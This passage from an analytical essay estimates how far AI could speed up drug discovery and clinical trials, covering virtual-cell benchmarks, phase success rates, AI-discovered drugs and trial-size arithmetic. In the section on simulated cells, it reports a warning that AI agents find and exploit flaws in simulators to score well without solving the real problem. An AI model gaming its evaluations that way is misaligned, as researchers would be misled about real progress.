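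*AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports Anthropic's claim that such searches could cut weeks or months of expert analysis to hours. If an expert would have needed one to three months, the speedup was about 33x to 100x, close to the Vienna group's figure for mental work. The comparison is rough because nobody gave a human team the same task, and the Copenhagen researchers with the similar unpublished finding may have made the discovery first.

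Human scientists then did the laboratory work. They found that the cell makes a set of distinct short RNAs from the repeats, which is also how CRISPR systems make the guides that lead them to their targets. They have not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs, and the system's function is still unknown. If Anthropic ran such searches back to back for a year, they would produce more than 7,000 reports, and each promising one would need its own experiments.

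Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect this problem to become widespread. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), they argue that as the cost of producing hypotheses approaches zero, testing them becomes the bottleneck, and that without more laboratory capacity AI will only move the backlog to the testing stage. They expect fields where a computer can check the answer to advance much faster than fields that need physical tests.

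### Whether simulated cells can replace experiments

The Vienna group deliberately left out one way around the bottleneck, a computer model that could predict what a cell would do, which biologists call a virtual cell. If one worked, researchers could skip many experiments, including some of the incompressible ones, and the group's estimates would be too low.

Developers usually train these models on experiments in which researchers switch single genes off or on in many cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. The model must then predict the effect of altering a gene, or adding a drug, that was not in its training data. Laboratories can now switch off tens of thousands of genes, one per cell, in a single experiment, but they could never test every combination of genes in every type of cell.

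The models do badly at the part that matters most, which is predicting the effects of new gene combinations and new drugs. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including three simple baselines, and found that the complex models did not consistently beat simple linear ones. In one test, each model had to predict the effect of altering two genes together, when its training data included both genes but not that pair. Every model correctly identified, on average, fewer than 10 of the 50 most affected genes. For new drugs, two of the models correctly predicted whether a gene's activity would rise or fall about 81% of the time, but they underestimated the overall size of the response by more than two-thirds.

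High scores on other tests can hide these errors. When Mao and colleagues tested nine models on cells from new donors, the predicted and actual changes correlated above 0.9 for every model, yet the models identified only about 35% of the 50 most affected genes. This is partly because cells respond to many different disturbances in much the same way, so a model that has learned only this shared response will look accurate even if it has learned nothing about the particular gene or drug.

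*AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the models add to the shared response by comparing them with a baseline that always predicted the average response in the training data, whichever gene the researchers had altered. In one line of human cells, the main model predicted the right direction of change for 2.3 more of the 100 most affected genes than the baseline did. In another line it did no better, and in a third dataset the result was unclear. These were fairly simple models, and larger ones might do better. The gain in the first cell line also grew as the researchers added training data, which suggests that more experiments would improve the predictions.

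AlphaFold is the best reason for optimism, because it replaced a great deal of laboratory work. Biologists took about 50 years to determine the structures of half of all human proteins, and in 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for all of them. But AlphaFold learned from a large, standardised collection of structures that those biologists had built, as Transformer points out, and no comparable dataset exists for cancer. Researchers generally have to kill a cell to measure what is in it, so they cannot follow the same cell as a disease develops.

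Whole animals are harder to predict than cells. When scientists deleted a gene called *Akt1* in mice, about 40% died soon after birth and the rest seemed normal. McCarty uses this example to show how other proteins can make up for a missing one. A good virtual cell would not be enough to predict these outcomes. AI could direct the collection of data on cells fairly quickly, since one experiment can cover thousands of genes, but data on how diseases develop in animals and people will take as long to collect as the diseases take to develop.

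Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to decide which experiments to run, not to replace them. They warn that AI agents are good at finding and exploiting flaws in a simulator to score well without solving the real problem. Choosing the best 100 of 10,000 possible experiments saves a lot of money, but it shortens the project only if it removes the need for a later round of experiments.

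Once the AI has sped up everything else, the 72-month project takes 12.8 months, 12 of which are spent waiting for living things. For the project to go ten times as fast, simulations would have to eliminate almost half of that waiting. Models that miss more than 40 of the 50 genes most affected by a new combination are not yet good enough to do that.

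## Estimating whether AI raises the share of drugs that work

Faster laboratory research gives companies more drug candidates to test in people, but at recent success rates, about 14 of every 15 candidates that enter human trials fail. If AI could pick better candidates, more drugs would reach patients from the same number of trials.

### Success rates by phase

People in the drug industry commonly assume that 10% of drugs entering Phase 1 will be approved. The figure comes from a 2014 study that found 10.4%. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) reports that updates found 9.6%, then 7.9%, and most recently 6.7% for 2014–2023. These studies count a drug tested against three diseases as three attempts. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counts each drug once and reports an average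 approval rate of 14.3% at 18 large companies, from 8% at AbbVie to 23% at Amgen. The usual 10% is a fair round number because it lies between the two counts.

Chancellor's rates for each phase show where an improvement would matter most:

| Stage | Success rate | Drugs left, out of 100 | Overall rate if every drug passed this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47.3% | 47 | 14.1% |
| Phase 2 | 28.0% | 13 | 23.9% |
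| Phase 3 | 55.0% | 7.3 | 12.2% |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 6.7 | 7.3% |

Multiplying the four rates gives an overall rate of 6.7% (0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067). Phase 2 has the most room for improvement. If every drug passed Phase 2, approvals would multiply by 3.6, compared with 2.1 for Phase 1 and 1.8 for Phase 3. Doubling the Phase 2 rate to 56% would double the overall rate to 13.4%.

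This would raise throughput without shortening the lag, because each drug would still spend as long in trials. It would also send twice as many drugs into Phase 3, which has the largest trials, unless companies started fewer drugs. Patients whose disease has no good drug might still get one sooner. If companies begin testing one new candidate for the disease each year, they will take 15 years on average to start testing one that succeeds. At the doubled rate, they will take seven or eight.

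Success rates are below average for most of the deadliest diseases. They are 6.0% for heart and circulatory disease, 5.3% for neurology, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for lung disease, compared with 19.1% for blood disorders and 17.0% for skin disease. A forecaster who counts approvals without asking what the drugs treat will probably overestimate how many deaths they prevent.

A low success rate can also reflect good judgement. The Phase 1 rate fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023, partly because companies now often enrol patients in Phase 1, look for early signs of benefit and stop weak drugs before the expensive trials. But in *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) reviewed six decades of studies and attributed 77% of failures to biological causes, such as poor safety or lack of benefit, rather than to business decisions or undisclosed reasons. Several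 of them work for groups that oppose animal experiments, so they have an interest in showing that animal tests let bad drugs through.

### Success rates of AI-discovered drugs

The most cited evidence on AI is *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024). It found that drugs from "AI-native" biotech companies, meaning those built around AI, had success rates of 80–90% in Phase 1 and about 40% in Phase 2. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* gives the underlying counts. More than 100 companies had put 75 compounds into trials since 2015. Of the 24 with a Phase 1 result, 21 had passed, as had 4 of the 10 with a Phase 2 result.

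If AI-discovered drugs really had these success rates, and average rates in later stages, 17.7% would reach approval. That is 2.6 times the industry's rate and slightly above the 16% that Narasimhan of Novartis hopes for. But the 40% success rate in Phase 2 comes from just ten drugs. If each had the ordinary 28% chance of passing, four or more would still pass about 30% of the time. Whether 40% is an improvement also depends on the comparison. Jayatunga and colleagues considered it in line with the historical average. The data company PitchBook compared it with an average of 29% and saw an improvement, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

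The Phase 1 result is less likely to be luck, but it provides little evidence about whether the drugs help patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug research, explains that Phase 1 mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs it and gets rid of it. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the drug's target makes patients better.

The Phase 1 drugs may also have been easier cases than average. Jayatunga and colleagues included existing drugs that AI had matched to new diseases, and many such drugs have already passed safety tests in people. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who argue that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Much of the data came from the companies' own announcements, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for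 Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out, and companies are more likely to announce successes than failures.

A 2026 analysis by the IQVIA Institute, part of a company that runs clinical trials, avoids some of these problems. Its researchers checked that AI had played a part in each AI programme and compared small companies that used AI with small companies that did not. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that the AI programmes passed Phase 1 75% of the time over the latest three years, substantially more often than the other companies' programmes. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2. This is mildly encouraging, because if AI had only helped weak drugs through Phase 1, more of the AI programmes should have failed in Phase 2. But the number of programmes was small, too few had reached Phase 3 to analyse,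 and the industry's overall success rate had not changed.

If the Phase 1 success rate rose from 47.3% to 75% across the industry and the later rates stayed the same, 10.6% of drug candidates would reach approval instead of 6.7%, or about 1.6 times as many.

### The leading candidates

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a progressive scarring of the lungs), is the best test so far of whether AI can choose a target. Insilico Medicine used AI both to design the molecule and to pick the protein it blocks, TNIK. According to one of the drug's lead investigators, nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the drug's Phase 2a trial, a small early version of Phase 2. For 12 weeks, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo, and neither they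 nor their doctors knew which.

The investigators measured how much air patients could force out after a full breath. Drug Discovery and Development reported that this volume rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo. Each of the four groups had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual patients could account for much of the difference. The results for quality of life were "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

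In China, Insilico skipped the larger second part of Phase 2 and went straight to Phase 3 (Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*). The first patient received a dose in September 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). About 320 patients will take rentosertib or a placebo for a year, and Insilico expects the main results in October 2029. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the company can go from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but then moves at the same pace as everyone else (Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026)).

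The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis that Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and Takeda is developing. In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA should decide whether to approve it in the first quarter of 2027, about seven years after Nimbus identified the compound in 2020.

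Nimbus developed zasocitinib by assessing more than 13,000 compounds with a mixture of machine learning and physics-based simulations, aiming them at a protein that scientists already knew was a promising target. If the FDA approves it, some people will call it the first AI drug, but Nimbus's research president, Peter Tummino, says that is "not the term I would use".

The industry has no agreed definition of "AI-discovered". Companies apply the term to drugs for which AI found the target, designed the molecule or suggested a new use. For estimating success rates, AI's role in choosing the target matters most, because Phase 2 exposes poor choices of target. Zasocitinib shows that computers can help design an excellent molecule for a known target, but it isn't evidence of whether AI can find new targets. Companies also used AI to design the molecule in most of the programmes in the IQVIA analysis,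 typically for a known target.

Several other candidates have failed, often because they did not seem to help patients enough:

- DSP-1181 appeared safe in Phase 1, but its developers dropped it anyway, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*.
- Recursion's REC-994 showed limited benefit, and BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug failed. Exscientia stopped a cancer programme when a competitor's results suggested that drugs of the same type did not work well. *AI in Drug Discovery* describes all three.
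- VRG50635, which Verge Genomics found with AI as a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, did not get past an early trial, as Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*.

Xu and colleagues reported positive results of their own, but they also wrote that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase 2 about as often as other drugs. IntuitionLabs quotes the passage.

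### Predictive validity

Before human trials, a company tests its drug candidates in lab dishes and animals to choose among them. The predictive validity of a test is how well it ranks drugs by their effect in people. Some tests rank them badly. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* followed 83 drug treatments that scientists had studied in small rodents for acute injuries. Only three became new drugs approved for the injury studied.

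Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a mathematical model to show how much predictive validity matters. Each drug candidate in the model has two scores, one for its result in the test and one for its effect in people, and both follow a bell curve. Predictive validity is the correlation between the two scores. At 1, the test ranks candidates in the same order as a human trial would, and at 0 its ranking is no better than chance. The company takes forward candidates that score above a cut-off in the test, and a candidate works if its effect in people is above another cut-off.

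The company can improve its choices in two ways. It can screen more candidates and keep only the very highest scorers, or it can find a test with a higher correlation. Suppose that one candidate in 100 would work in people, and that the company takes forward the top one in 1,000 on a test with a correlation of 0.4. The model then gives these results:

| Screening | Correlation | Chosen candidates that work |
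|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 14% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 21% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 28% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 23% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 | 35% |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps slightly more than screening ten times as many candidates. Extra screening helps little when the test is very poor. At a correlation of 0.1, 2.3% of the chosen candidates work. Screening 100 times as many candidates raises that share to 3.0%, while raising the correlation to 0.2 doubles it to 4.6%. Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern across much of the range they examined, although most drug researchers would consider a change of 0.1 too small to notice.

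Several mediocre tests don't make up for the lack of a good one. In another of the paper's examples, one candidate in ten works and each test passes the top tenth. One test with a correlation of 0.9 needs 14 candidates to find one that works. Two tests at 0.7 need 33, and three at 0.6 need 70.

The model helps explain Eroom's law, the long decline in new drugs per dollar of research. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many compounds a year, but more compounds are of little use without a good way to choose among them. Scannell and Bosley also suspect that once a good test has led to good drugs for a disease, researchers have less reason to keep working on that disease and move on to diseases with worse tests.

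In the model, an AI that only designs more molecules is like a bigger screen, while one that chooses better targets raises the correlation. The model doesn't show whether AI will choose better targets, and nobody knows the correlation for most real tests. But the trial results so far are what we would expect if AI had improved the molecules and not yet the choice of targets.

### Learning from human trials

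To improve a test, researchers need to know which of its past predictions came true in people, and they learn this mostly from trials. Few such results exist. Chancellor's ten years of data cover 10,954 attempts to develop a drug for a disease. At a 6.7% success rate, that means about 730 successes across every field of medicine.

AI can learn instead from laboratory experiments, which are far more numerous, but it may then repeat their errors. Scannell and Bosley show that adding a second test can make a company's choices worse if its results agree closely with the first test but poorly with the results in people. An AI trained mainly on data from mice could be such a test.

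Results from human trials also arrive slowly. Suppose an AI finds a new way to choose drug targets in 2027. Drugs aimed at those targets have to go through laboratory work, Phase 1 and most of Phase 2 before anyone knows whether the choices were better. Testing many targets at once would not shorten that wait.

Optimists reply that AI could learn much more from past trials. Abhishaike Mahajan, who works for Noetik, a start-up that uses AI to develop cancer treatments, makes this case in *AI After Drug Development*. In many failed cancer trials, a small share of patients responded to the drug. If a model trained on human tumours could identify such patients in advance, a company could test the drug only on them, and the same drug might succeed. Mahajan hopes to cut the failure rate of cancer drugs from 95% to 70%, which would make each candidate six times as likely to be approved.

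Artera AI has already built one such tool, an FDA-approved test that predicts which men with prostate cancer will respond to a hormone-blocking treatment. It developed the test using stored samples from other companies' Phase 3 trials. Old samples are hard to get, because companies often throw them away or don't want to share them. Mahajan expects the approach to work eventually, but says it is "not obviously true that any of it has borne fruit yet". Jayanth, one of Jayatunga's co-authors, also expects AI to raise success rates in Phases 2 and 3, by improving the choice of targets.

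*Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials* reports that Pfizer's Phase 2 success rate rose from 19% to 53% when the company began using biomarkers, which are measurable signs of what a drug is doing in the body, to decide which drugs to continue. This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, and Pfizer may have made other changes at the same time. A company can also raise its success rate by taking fewer risks. Chancellor notes that if every programme were designed to succeed, the industry would produce only imitations of existing drugs.

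If AI doubled the Phase 2 success rate to 56% and also raised the Phase 1 rate to IQVIA's 75%, 21% of drugs entering trials would reach approval, 3.2 times the present share. So far, trials of AI drugs provide some evidence for only the Phase 1 improvement. The number of approvals would also overstate the benefit if the drugs were approved for narrower groups of patients. For example, six times as many cancer drugs, each suitable for a quarter as many people, would reach only 1.5 times as many patients, though those patients would be more likely to benefit.

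## Estimating how far clinical trials can be shortened

Trials in people take up most of a drug's lag, and they have recently become slower. The median time from the start of Phase 1 to approval fell to 8.9 years in 2024 but rose to 10 years in 2025, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), by an executive at the trials company IQVIA. Roland, also of IQVIA, sees no sign yet that AI has sped up development overall.

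### Where the time goes

The most detailed figures are for Phase 3. Once a company has approved the plan for a trial, it has to sign up hospitals, satisfy ethics committees and train staff. These steps took an average of 211 days in 2016–2021, up from 163 in 2011–2015, according to CenterWatch's *Phase 3 Trials Significantly Rising in Complexity, Says CSDD* (2023).

The company then has to find patients. *Changes in key recruitment performance metrics from 2008–2019* (Brøgger-Mikkelsen, Zibert and colleagues, 2022) found that Phase 3 trials completed in 2016–2019 took a median of 28 months, and that recruitment took 18 months. The median trial used 64 sites, mostly hospitals and clinics, and each site enrolled about six people, or one every two and a half months. The remaining 10 months or so are mainly follow-up of the last patients to join.

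There are also gaps between trials, while the company studies the results, decides whether to continue and sets up the next trial. IQVIA (2025) put these gaps at 17 months per drug in 2024, down from 32 in 2022. They grew by 3 months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

| Part of the process | Typical length | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 7 months in Phase 3 | Draft documents, choose hospitals |
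| Recruitment | 18 months in Phase 3 | Search medical records for suitable patients |
| Follow-up after the last patient joins | About 10 months in Phase 3 | Little, unless the drug works better or the endpoint changes |
| Analysis | Weeks to months | Check and analyse the data much faster |
| Gaps between phases | 17 months in total, including some start-up | Speed up decisions, prepare the next trial early |

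These figures allow a rough estimate of the speedup for a whole drug. Applied Clinical Trials' *Applying Pre-Pandemic Benchmarks to Assess Future Speed Strategies* (2020) reports averages of 14.8 months for a Phase 1 trial, 30 for Phase 2 and 28.5 for Phase 3. Together, the trials take up 73 of the 90 months that drugs spent in clinical testing, which leaves 17 for the gaps, in line with IQVIA's figure. Assuming that recruitment takes the same share of every phase as in Phase 3, the 90 months consist of 47 of recruitment, 26 of follow-up and 17 of gaps. If AI halved the recruitment and the gaps, testing would take 58 months, a speedup of 1.5x. If it cut both to a quarter, testing would take 42 months, a speedup of 2.1x. Even with instant recruitment and no gaps, the 26 months of follow-up would limit the speedup to 3.4x.

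Halving recruitment time would reverse a long trend. Median Phase 3 recruitment took 13 months in 2008–2011 and has become slower since, even though software for finding patients has improved a great deal. IQVIA (2026) attributes part of the recent slowdown to cancer trials, a third of which now test newer treatments, such as cell therapies, that need specialised hospitals and specific kinds of patients. AI can find a suitable patient in a database in seconds, but a doctor still has to explain the trial, and the patient has to agree and be able to travel to the hospital.

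### The one-year drug

Amodei thinks trials can become much shorter because he attributes much of their length to the drugs being tested, most of which he says barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so investigators need a huge trial to tell whether it is worth taking. He expects a drug that works very well to take about a year from start to finish, and thinks many such drugs could go through trials at the same time.

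Statisticians can test part of this claim with Schoenfeld's formula, which *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* uses to plan a heart failure trial. If half the patients receive the drug and half a placebo:

Outcomes needed = 4(z1 + z2)² ÷ (ln hazard ratio)²

The hazard ratio is the rate of outcomes, such as heart attacks, in treated patients divided by the rate in the control group. A drug that cuts the risk by 20% has a hazard ratio of 0.8. The symbol "ln" means the natural logarithm. The two z values depend on how sure the investigators want to be. The usual value of z1 is 1.96, which gives a useless drug only a 5% chance of seeming to make a difference. Setting z2 to 1.28 gives the trial 90% power, or a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit. The numerator is then about 42.

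For a 20% cut in risk, the logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223, its square is 0.0498, and 42 divided by 0.0498 is about 844. *An approach to trial design and analysis* gives 845 for the same case. The table applies the formula to a disease in which 2% of untreated patients have a heart attack each year.

| Cut in risk | Outcomes needed | Patients needed for a one-year trial | Time needed with 10,000 patients |
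|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,786 | 199,000 | 20 years |
| 20% | 844 | 47,000 | 4.7 years |
| 50% | 88 | 5,900 | 7 months |
| 90% | 8 | 730 | 4 weeks |

Amodei is right that drugs with large effects need smaller trials. Testing a drug that halves the risk takes about a tenth as many outcomes as testing one that cuts it by 20%. The formula becomes unreliable when there are very few outcomes, and no regulator would approve a heart drug based on eight heart attacks. But a trial with several times that many would still be small.

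Very effective drugs have gone faster, though none has come close to a year. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) analysed 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020, which spent a median of 8.3 years in clinical development. The fastest two were osimertinib, a lung cancer drug that took 984 days (2.7 years), and elexacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug that took 1,043. Both work very well for the right patients. Osimertinib's time was about a third of the median, but still almost three times Amodei's year. It was first approved through accelerated approval, and the FDA gave it full approval 16 months later. Experience also helped elexacaftor, since its maker had already developed three other cystic fibrosis drugs, each of which took more than 2,000 days.

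### What a large effect cannot shorten

The formula assumes that the drug starts working on the first day. Amodei hopes for drugs that stop cancers at their earliest stage, but many tumours that doctors will diagnose in the next few years have already grown past it. In a trial of such a drug, both groups would at first have similar numbers of cancers, however well the drug worked. Alzheimer's disease poses the same problem, because changes in the brain begin a decade or more before symptoms.

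Investigators also have to look for harms, and a larger benefit does not help them find harms sooner. If none of the people treated suffers a particular harm, investigators use the "rule of three" to conclude that its true rate is probably below three divided by the number of people treated. For example, if a drug causes liver failure in 1 person in 1,000, the chance that 3,000 people all escape it is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A trial that treats 3,000 people without a case therefore rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. If ten million people later took the drug, as many as 10,000 could still have liver failure.

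The rule also applies only to harms that appear during the trial. For drugs meant for long-term use, the FDA recommends treating at least 100 people for a year, because some serious harms may appear only after six months. Even if none of those 100 people were harmed, that would rule out only late harms that affect more than about 3 in 100. The year of treatment would take up Amodei's whole year, unless the first patients in Phase 1 kept taking the drug during the later trials.

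How much a rare side effect matters depends on the patient. Someone with months to live would accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of liver failure for a cure. A healthy 50-year-old taking a pill to prevent dementia has much less reason to, so preventive drugs need the longest trials to establish safety as well as benefit.

### Teslo's reply

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, disputes the one-year forecast. She attributes it to Amodei's February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, but in the transcript the host, Dwarkesh Patel, supposes that trials take a year. Amodei says only that they will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Her criticism still applies to him because the one-year figure appears in his essay.

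Teslo argues that Amodei confuses the chance that a trial will succeed with the time it takes. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs in rats whose ovaries have been removed, and the results predict the effect in women unusually well. As a result, 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. Yet the trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, because investigators have to wait until enough participants have had fractures. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. If a high chance of success automatically made trials quick, osteoporosis should have been one of the first diseases to benefit.

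The example shows that a high success rate does not make trials short, but Amodei's claim is about how well a drug works, and a drug can be almost certain to work while helping only a little. New osteoporosis drugs have to improve on existing ones, which already prevent many fractures. Suppose that 1.8% of patients on an existing drug have a fracture each year and that a new drug cuts this by 20%. By the formula, a trial would need about 52,000 patient-years, or 13,000 people for four years, which is the size of trial that Teslo describes. If the new drug halved the rate instead, a trial with the same 13,000 people would take six months. The size and length of osteoporosis trials are therefore what Amodei would expect for drugs that are only slightly better than existing ones.

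One reader wrote in comments published by Asimov Press that if every patient with a chronic disease were perfectly healthy a few months after taking a new drug, nobody would need 15 years of studies to see that it worked. Insulin is one precedent. In 1922 doctors began giving it to children who were dying of diabetes, and the children recovered so quickly that nobody needed a large trial to see the benefit.

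A cure is obvious only if the patients are visibly ill beforehand and would not have recovered on their own. A woman with weak bones usually feels well until she breaks one, and a man with narrowing arteries may feel well until his heart attack. Neither can tell whether a drug has prevented anything, and their doctors can find out only by comparing groups of patients. Heart disease and stroke kill more people than anything else, so this limits the counter-reply considerably. The same reader expected trials of a near-certain cure to take "a couple years", which is closer to osimertinib's record than to Amodei's estimate.

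### The COVID vaccine trials

The COVID vaccines are the best evidence that trials can take less than a year. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial in late July 2020 and enrolled more than 43,000 people in under four months. By mid-November, 162 people in the placebo group had caught COVID, compared with 8 in the vaccine group, a reduction of 95%. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use in December, less than eight months after the first volunteer received it. According to Applied Clinical Trials, a Phase 3 vaccine trial took about three years before the pandemic, and drugs for infections and immune diseases took about eight years to go from first human test to approval. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine reached emergency authorisation in about a twelfth of those eight years.

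The infection rate in the vaccine trial was not especially unusual. Suppose 43,000 people joined a heart trial, half of them on placebo with a 2% yearly risk of a heart attack. In four months, about 140 people on placebo would have a heart attack. If the drug cut the risk by 95%, only about 7 people taking it would. A heart trial could therefore produce a clear result as quickly as the vaccine trial did, if the drug worked as well as the vaccine and took effect almost immediately.

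Recruitment was far more unusual. The vaccine trial enrolled over 10,000 people a month, while the median Phase 3 trial in Brøgger-Mikkelsen and colleagues' data enrolled 20. Millions of people were eager to volunteer, and almost any adult could take part. Companies also overlapped the trial phases, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Scientists already knew which viral protein to target from research on earlier coronaviruses.

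Regulators also accepted less safety data than usual. They required at least two months of follow-up for half the participants, and full approval of the Pfizer vaccine came only in August 2021. By then doctors had found that it sometimes caused heart inflammation, mostly in young men and teenage boys, at a rate of very roughly 1 in 10,000 in the group at highest risk. About 21,700 people had received the vaccine in the trial, enough to rule out harms more common than about 1 in 7,000 across the whole group, but too few of them were young men to rule out harms that rare in young men alone. In a pandemic the vaccine's benefits easily justified this risk. For a drug against a mild condition, regulators would have had good reason to wait.

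### Surrogate endpoints

When the outcome is slow to appear, a surrogate endpoint can save more time than faster recruitment. People with HIV, for example, usually live with the virus for years before they develop AIDS, so a trial that waits for AIDS or death is slow. But effective drugs reduce the amount of virus in the blood within weeks. In the 1990s researchers used this measure to test combinations of drugs, and deaths from HIV in the United States nearly halved between 1996 and 1997 as the combinations came into use. The surrogate works well because the virus causes the disease, so a drug that keeps the virus down also prevents most of the damage.

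Fluoride treatment for osteoporosis shows how a surrogate can fail. In a trial published in 1990, 202 women took fluoride or a placebo for four years. Fluoride increased the density of their spines by 35%, but the new bone was weaker, and the women taking fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group. A trial that measured only density would have made a harmful drug look like one of the best available.

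Bone density has predicted fractures much better for other osteoporosis drugs, and if investigators could rely on it, they could test a new drug in far fewer women. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density as an endpoint. She blames the delay on trial data scattered among companies, a lack of funding for work that benefits everyone, and a slow official process. AI could have analysed the data quickly once someone had collected it, but the other steps caused most of the delay.

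AI may also find new surrogates by searching old trials for early signs that predicted later outcomes. To check a surrogate, researchers need several trials that measured both the sign and the outcome, preferably with different kinds of drug. As the fluoride trial showed, a surrogate that holds for ten similar drugs may fail for one that works in a new way, and people most hope AI will find new ways of treating disease. Surrogates will therefore probably save the most time for the second and later drugs of each kind, after the first has gone through a long trial.

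Surrogates also affect which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that 92% of approvals for blood cancers used surrogates, compared with about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112% more private research. The researchers estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner would increase investment by 7% to 23%. If AI makes drugs easier to invent but trials stay slow, companies may develop most of the new candidates for diseases with quick endpoints, even if other diseases kill more people.

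### Trials of treatments for ageing

Ageing has the slowest outcomes of all, and even an extraordinary drug would take years to prove itself. In rich countries, about 2% of 70-year-olds die each year, and the death rate doubles roughly every eight years of age. Suppose that a drug halves the speed of ageing. After eight years, the people taking it will have aged by only four. But after one year they will be only six months younger, biologically, than the people on placebo, and their death rate will be only 4% lower. Schoenfeld's formula then gives these approximate sizes for a trial in 70-year-olds:

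| Length of trial | Average cut in the death rate | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 4.3 million |
| 5 years | 11% | 29,000 |
| 10 years | 21% | 3,000 |

A treatment that reversed ageing would be much easier to test than one that only slowed it. If it quickly gave 70-year-olds the bodies of 62-year-olds, it would halve their death rate, and a one-year trial would need about 5,900 people. Forecasters who expect AI to extend life should therefore say whether they expect it to slow ageing or reverse it.

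For a drug that only slows ageing, investigators would need a biomarker of how fast a person is ageing. Amodei thinks a reliable one might be the most important missing tool, provided that a drug cannot improve the biomarker without also slowing ageing. The best-known candidates are "epigenetic clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on their DNA. They predict deaths to some extent, but a drug might slow the clock without extending life, just as dyeing grey hair hides a sign of age without extending life. To show that such a drug does extend life, researchers would need one that works in humans and a trial long enough to prove it.

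Ageing researchers have not agreed on what to measure. In The Scientist's *The Translatability Gap*, Sherry Zhang of the Buck Institute says that doctors, policymakers and others define "healthspan", the healthy part of life, differently. Her colleague Nathan Price points out that AI is rapidly improving researchers' ability to search the literature but not their ability to run safety trials.

### A range for the speedup

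The evidence supports different speedups for different kinds of treatment. The table compares each with the 90 months (7.5 years) that drugs have recently spent in clinical testing. The last row assumes that AI shortens Phases 1 and 2 to a total of one to two years.

| Kind of treatment | Time in trials with AI | Speedup of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Modest benefit, with recruitment and gaps cut to between a half and a quarter | 3.5 to 5 years | 1.5x to 2x |
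| Large, quick benefit | 2 to 3 years | 2.5x to 4x |
| Large, quick benefit, tested as the COVID vaccines were | Under 1 year | Over 7.5x |
| Prevention that takes five years to show a benefit, without a surrogate | 6 to 7 years | 1.1x to 1.3x |

Amodei's one-year drug belongs in the third row. The second row is a better guess for most very effective drugs, because it matches the fastest such drugs so far and does not depend on an emergency.

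### Whether patients and hospitals would run short

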